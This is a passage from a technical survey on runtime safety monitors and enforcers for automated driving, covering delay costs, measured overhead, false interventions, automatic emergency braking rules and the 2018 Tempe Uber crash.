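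Calibration makes the monitor catch about as many dangerous plans as intended, but it cannot make a weak model better at distinguishing dangerous plans from safe ones, so false alarms rise steeply. A stronger model could reduce them but would probably take longer to answer. The test scenes had the same three types of hazard as the calibration scenes (a car braking hard, pedestrians on the road and a wall). Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical assumption behind the guarantee may not hold even for these test scenes. A hazard of a fourth type would weaken the guarantee further.

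Rules can also refer to the network's internal representation of the scene. An *embedding* is the list of numbers to which a network reduces an image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) checks temporal rules directly on embeddings, using a conformal threshold to limit missed events. A condition such as "close to a pedestrian" becomes a distance between embeddings instead of a distance in metres. This requires no object list, but a traffic lawyer would find such a rule even harder to check than a formula. If the network gives two different scenes nearly the same embedding, the rule cannot distinguish them.

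Some developers make their models easier to check by adding outputs. InterFuser, an end-to-end network from 2022, produces a map of nearby objects and the state of the traffic light along with its trajectory, and a separate controller uses these to limit the car's speed. Models that combine driving with language can also describe the scene in words. These outputs are most useful when they contradict the plan, such as when the map shows a pedestrian in the path of the trajectory. They help much less when the network misses a pedestrian, because the map and the trajectory come from the same internal representation and are likely to share the error.

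## Delay and unneeded interventions

A lower alarm threshold or a second detector catches more dangers, but it also raises more false alarms and usually takes more computing time. Every enforcer, even one proved sound, causes some delay and some unneeded interventions. Delay lengthens the gap the car must keep to the vehicle ahead, and an unneeded intervention can itself cause a crash.

### Delay as distance

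If two cars drive at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the safe gap between them is the speed multiplied by the rear car's response time. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), an enforcer that adds 12 milliseconds to the response time therefore adds 0.36 metres to the gap. The increase is larger if the rear car might be accelerating. With the RSS formula, a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², each extra millisecond adds 4.3 centimetres instead of 3.

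The wait between checks often adds more delay than computing does. An enforcer that checks ten times a second may not respond to a danger until 100 milliseconds after it appears, and a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. With one check a second, as in the slower runs by Bombarda and colleagues, the car can travel 30 metres before the enforcer responds. Cutting the computing time from 12 to 6 milliseconds shortens the distance by 18 centimetres, while checking twenty times a second instead of ten shortens it by up to 1.5 metres.

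### Why an in-line check has to wait

A passive monitor works on copies of the messages, so a slow one delays only its own verdict, unless it shares a processor or network with the driving software.

An enforcer between two modules has to hold each message until it has a verdict, because the control module may act on a trajectory as soon as it arrives. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, the proxy waits for the oracle once per topic message and twice per service call, because both the request and the response have to be checked. All messages through one proxy share a single connection to the oracle, so a slow check on one command can delay an unrelated one.

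Engineers can avoid the wait by letting a command through and correcting it later. If a planner replaces its trajectory ten times a second, the enforcer has 100 milliseconds to check each plan while the car drives the first few metres of it. The car must still be able to recover after those metres, so the enforcer has to intervene earlier. SOTER's switch works this way, which is why its smallest permitted gap grows with the time between checks.

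### Measured overhead

Researchers have measured the computing time of several enforcers, under very different conditions:

| Mechanism | Time added | Distance at 30 m/s | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDriver | 1.5 to 2.3 ms per plan on average, 11.3 ms at most | 4 to 7 cm, 34 cm at most | Apollo 7.0 in a simulator, on desktop computers |
| Hybrid-automaton enforcer | 4.67 ms per event on average | 14 cm | one 15-second trace with one command a second, on a laptop-class processor |
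| Mission-level monitor | 0.08 ms per step on average | 2 mm | simulated motorway, Python program |
| Simplex switch in the same study | 12.2 ms per step on average | 37 cm | the same simulated motorway |
| ROSMonitoring's proxy for ROS 2 actions | 5.5 to 16.8 ms per action (median) | 16 to 50 cm | very short actions and an oracle that approves everything |

None of these mechanisms would need much extra distance, but the figures are hard to compare. The ROS figure covers a whole action, from request to result, so only part of it delays the start of a manoeuvre. The hybrid-automaton figure is tiny for a controller that issues one command a second, but the same check would take up almost half of each cycle in a control module that sends a command every 10 milliseconds.

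The gap also has to cover the longest delay, so a safety argument can't rely on the average. REDriver's longest check took about five times as long as its average one, and the other studies report no maximum. Even a measured maximum could be exceeded, which is why de Niza and colleagues added a time limit and a default command to their enforcer.

An enforcer's computing time is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. On Tsai and Hariri's motorway, predicting whether the car would stay clear of other vehicles took 0.075 milliseconds. Also predicting the mission's progress added only 0.005 milliseconds but accounted for nearly all of the improvement in mission success. The Simplex switch took about 150 times as long as the mission monitor and brought no improvement. However, the researchers adapted the switch from another project, so some of the difference in time probably comes from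 the code rather than the architecture.

The ROS study is the most thorough on how overhead grows. Its test action computes a Fibonacci sequence, publishes the unfinished sequence after each new number, and returns the complete one. The researchers varied the number of goals, the length of the sequence and the number of client–server pairs, and ran more than eight million goals in total, half of them with monitoring. They found that:

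- The added time grew almost in proportion to the number of goals, so the proxy did not become slower over a long run.
- Longer sequences cost more. The median rose from 5.5 milliseconds per action for a sequence of two numbers to 16.8 for a sequence of twenty.
- With the longest sequences, spreading the same number of goals over more client–server pairs made the monitored system about 17% slower, compared with about 8% without monitoring.

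The median run took 6.5 times as long with the proxy as without it. In the largest setting, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. These ratios are large mainly because the Fibonacci goals finish in a few milliseconds. A lane change takes several seconds, so an extra 17 milliseconds would hardly matter.

A lane change, however, would also publish progress reports for several seconds, and each one has to pass through the proxy. Going from two numbers to twenty added about 0.6 milliseconds per additional number, including the time for its progress report. At ten reports a second, the proxy could easily keep up. But the oracle in the test approved every message without evaluating a rule, and the client sent its goals one at a time. Evaluating a real rule and handling several simultaneous actions would both add to the delay.

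### Four ways to measure an intervention

An enforcer with no measurable delay can still make the car unpleasant or dangerous to ride in. Researchers use several measures of this intrusiveness, and each of them can miss something important:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans or commands changed | How often the enforcer acts | Whether it moved a waypoint by a centimetre or stopped the car |
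| Size of the change | The difference between the original and the changed plan, for example in metres | Small changes that add up over many plans |
| Unneeded interventions | Cases in which the car would have complied anyway | Nothing, in principle, but someone has to establish what would have happened |
| Trip time | The effect on the whole drive | Interventions that slow the car down in one place and speed it up in another |

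REDriver's results show how far the measures can disagree. At the double-lined junction, changes that were small when measured as distance shortened the average trip by more than a third, which is a large effect on the drive, though an improvement. Sun and colleagues convert every change into a difference in position, and they conclude that REDriver changes the plan only slightly because the average stays below one metre at every threshold they tried. They convert a change in speed by multiplying it by the short time to the next waypoint, so raising the speed by 2 m/s for a tenth of a second counts as 0.2 metres.

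Whether an intervention was needed depends on the rule used to judge it. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* intervened five times in its 15-second trace. Its automaton required all five interventions, although none was needed under the looser 10-metre rule that the automaton was meant to secure.

Tsai and Hariri measure the *false rejection rate*, the share of feasible commands that the monitor rejects, on drives without any faults:

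| Steps predicted | False rejection rate | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 8% | 83% |
| 6 | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 2% | 100% |

They describe these rates as relatively low, but for a car that makes one decision a second, a rate of 8% means an unneeded rejection about every 12 seconds. The rates follow no clear trend. The success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting, so the table gives only a rough idea of how often the monitor intervenes without reason.

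### A threshold that is slightly too high

A higher robustness threshold makes REDriver act earlier, but it also makes it change more lawful plans. Sun and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 1.2, with 100 runs each. At the single-direction junction, they found:

| Threshold | Plans changed | Lawful runs out of 100 | Average trip (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | none | 18 | 57.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 24 | 55.9 |
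| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85 | 56.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 96 | 57.6 |
| 1.0 | 42.6% | 35 | 57.1 |
| 1.2 | 41.2% | 24 | 56.6 |

When REDriver's threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of plans it changed stayed almost the same, but the number of lawful runs more than tripled, apparently because the repairs came at better moments. At a threshold of 0, REDriver acts only on plans that already break the rule, which Sun and colleagues note is sometimes too late.

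Raising REDriver's threshold from 0.9 to 1.0, however, increased the number of plans it changed per trip from about 15 to about 170 and reduced the number of lawful runs from 96 to 35. Many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so a threshold of 1 treats ordinary driving as a near violation. For the red-light rule, that value depends on the numbers used to code the light's colours. If a programmer had coded red as 5 instead of 2, plans for driving through on green would score 4, and the sudden increase in changed plans would come at a different threshold. A threshold tuned on one version of the software may therefore be badly wrong after a harmless-looking change to the message format.

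The average trip took 56 to 58 seconds at every threshold in the table, so an engineer looking only at trip times would not have noticed a difference between thresholds.

The same step from 0.9 to 1.0 had different effects at the other two junctions. At the double-lined junction, the share of changed plans rose from 7.5% to 17.3%, lawful runs fell from 99 to 80 and the average trip took seven seconds longer. At the T-junction, the share rose from 7.8% to 52.1%. REDriver made about 200 more repairs per trip there, but the number of lawful runs barely changed (42 and 43).

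These experiments all used scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law. They did not measure the rate of unneeded interventions in ordinary driving, where most interventions would be unneeded because there is so little to correct.

### One error in 100,000 checks

Suppose an enforcer checks the car's plan ten times a second and wrongly intervenes in one check out of 100,000. At 36,000 checks an hour, it intervenes unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. A fleet that makes 14 million trips a year, as Waymo's did in 2025, would have over a million unneeded interventions a year if the average trip took 15 minutes.

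If the car needs an intervention once in 1,000 hours, the enforcer makes about 360 unneeded interventions for each needed one, even if it never misses a danger. To reduce the unneeded ones to one in 10,000 hours, the enforcer would have to intervene wrongly in only one check out of 360 million. Engineers would need about 30,000 hours of recordings without an unneeded intervention to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours.

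Developers can collect these hours without risk by running the enforcer as a passive monitor on cars that people drive, and recording when it would have intervened. Pek and Althoff did this on their drives near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, they judged 54 of the 6,157 interventions (0.9%) to be unjustified. Their verifier would have needed much better maps and right-of-way rules before anyone could let it intervene in traffic.

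The consequences of an unneeded intervention depend on how hard and how long the car brakes. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes to a standstill for an obstacle that isn't there, and a driver 30 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, needs 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind would need a 45-metre gap, so the cars collide. If the front car instead brakes at 6 m/s² for only half a second, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before the driver reacts. An enforcer that can quickly withdraw a mistaken intervention is therefore much safer than one that always completes the stop.

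The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to intervene only after two consecutive alarms. If errors were independent, two wrong checks in a row would occur about once in 30 years of driving, and the extra check would add a delay of only 0.1 seconds, or 3 metres at 30 m/s. Errors are rarely independent, though. A metal plate that looks like an obstacle in one radar reading will probably look like one in the next, so the enforcer may have to wait much longer before it acts, while the car gets closer to any real pedestrian.

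### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a runtime enforcer that many drivers already have in their cars. It uses a camera, a radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The driver takes the place of the planner, and AEB inserts the missing command.

Almost every new car in the United States has automatic emergency braking (AEB). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). IIHS research in 2017 found that cars with collision warnings and AEB had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as comparable cars without them. No other mechanism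 described so far has comparable evidence from ordinary roads.

AEB can also brake without reason. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, and in 2024 it expanded the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles. Complaints show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because most drivers who experience one false activation never report it. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. A communication fault between two chips had led the software to miscalculate the speed of other vehicles, so the braking logic may have worked as designed but received wrong data.

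The pledge sets a low standard. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do far better, according to IIHS, but most cannot reliably meet the federal rule.

Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Systems will have to prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They will also have to operate at up to 90 mph, even at speeds where they can no longer prevent a collision.

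High speeds make false alarms harder to avoid. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. At the higher speed, the system must therefore decide whether to brake when an object is six times as far away. The object then fills far less of the camera image, and more could still happen before the car reaches it.

The rule includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. AEB must not add substantial braking in either test. These tests can catch a crude design error, but they cannot show whether a car brakes without reason once in three hours or once in 10,000 hours.

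Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. The agency is asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. But to justify the delay, it cites preliminary tests in which AEB on 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light, which is the opposite error.

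Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of automated cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers longer to make the braking work. The comparison is only partly fair, because an automated car usually has more sensors than an ordinary one. Neither the group nor the agency estimates how many false activations a stricter system would cause, so it is hard to judge whether two more years are justified, given the crashes the delay would fail to prevent.

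### Tempe: one second of waiting

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019.

Uber had built in a delay called *action suppression*. When the driving system identified a danger that required emergency braking, it held back the braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. The developers were worried that false alarms would cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

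| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar first detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s (70 km/h). |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, and action suppression began. |
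| 0.2 s | The suppression ended. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at about 17 m/s (63 km/h). |

The one-second wait used up nearly all the remaining time. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 7 m/s instead of 17. Brakes take time to build up force, so the actual benefit would have been smaller.

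When the suppression ended, the car still did not brake hard. Uber had designed the system to brake at maximum force only if this could prevent the collision, and otherwise to alert the operator and slow down gradually. The board found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. But the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive operator.

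The car, a Volvo, also had its own AEB, which Uber switched off whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with AEB switched on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

A false alarm causes less disruption if the car responds early and gently. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped with less than 2 m/s² of braking, about as much as for an ordinary traffic light. If the object had turned out to be harmless, the car could have released the brakes after a second or two, having lost a few metres per second. Uber's system had no such intermediate response to an object it could not identify. After the crash, the company removed the one-second suppression and left Volvo's AEB switched on during tests.
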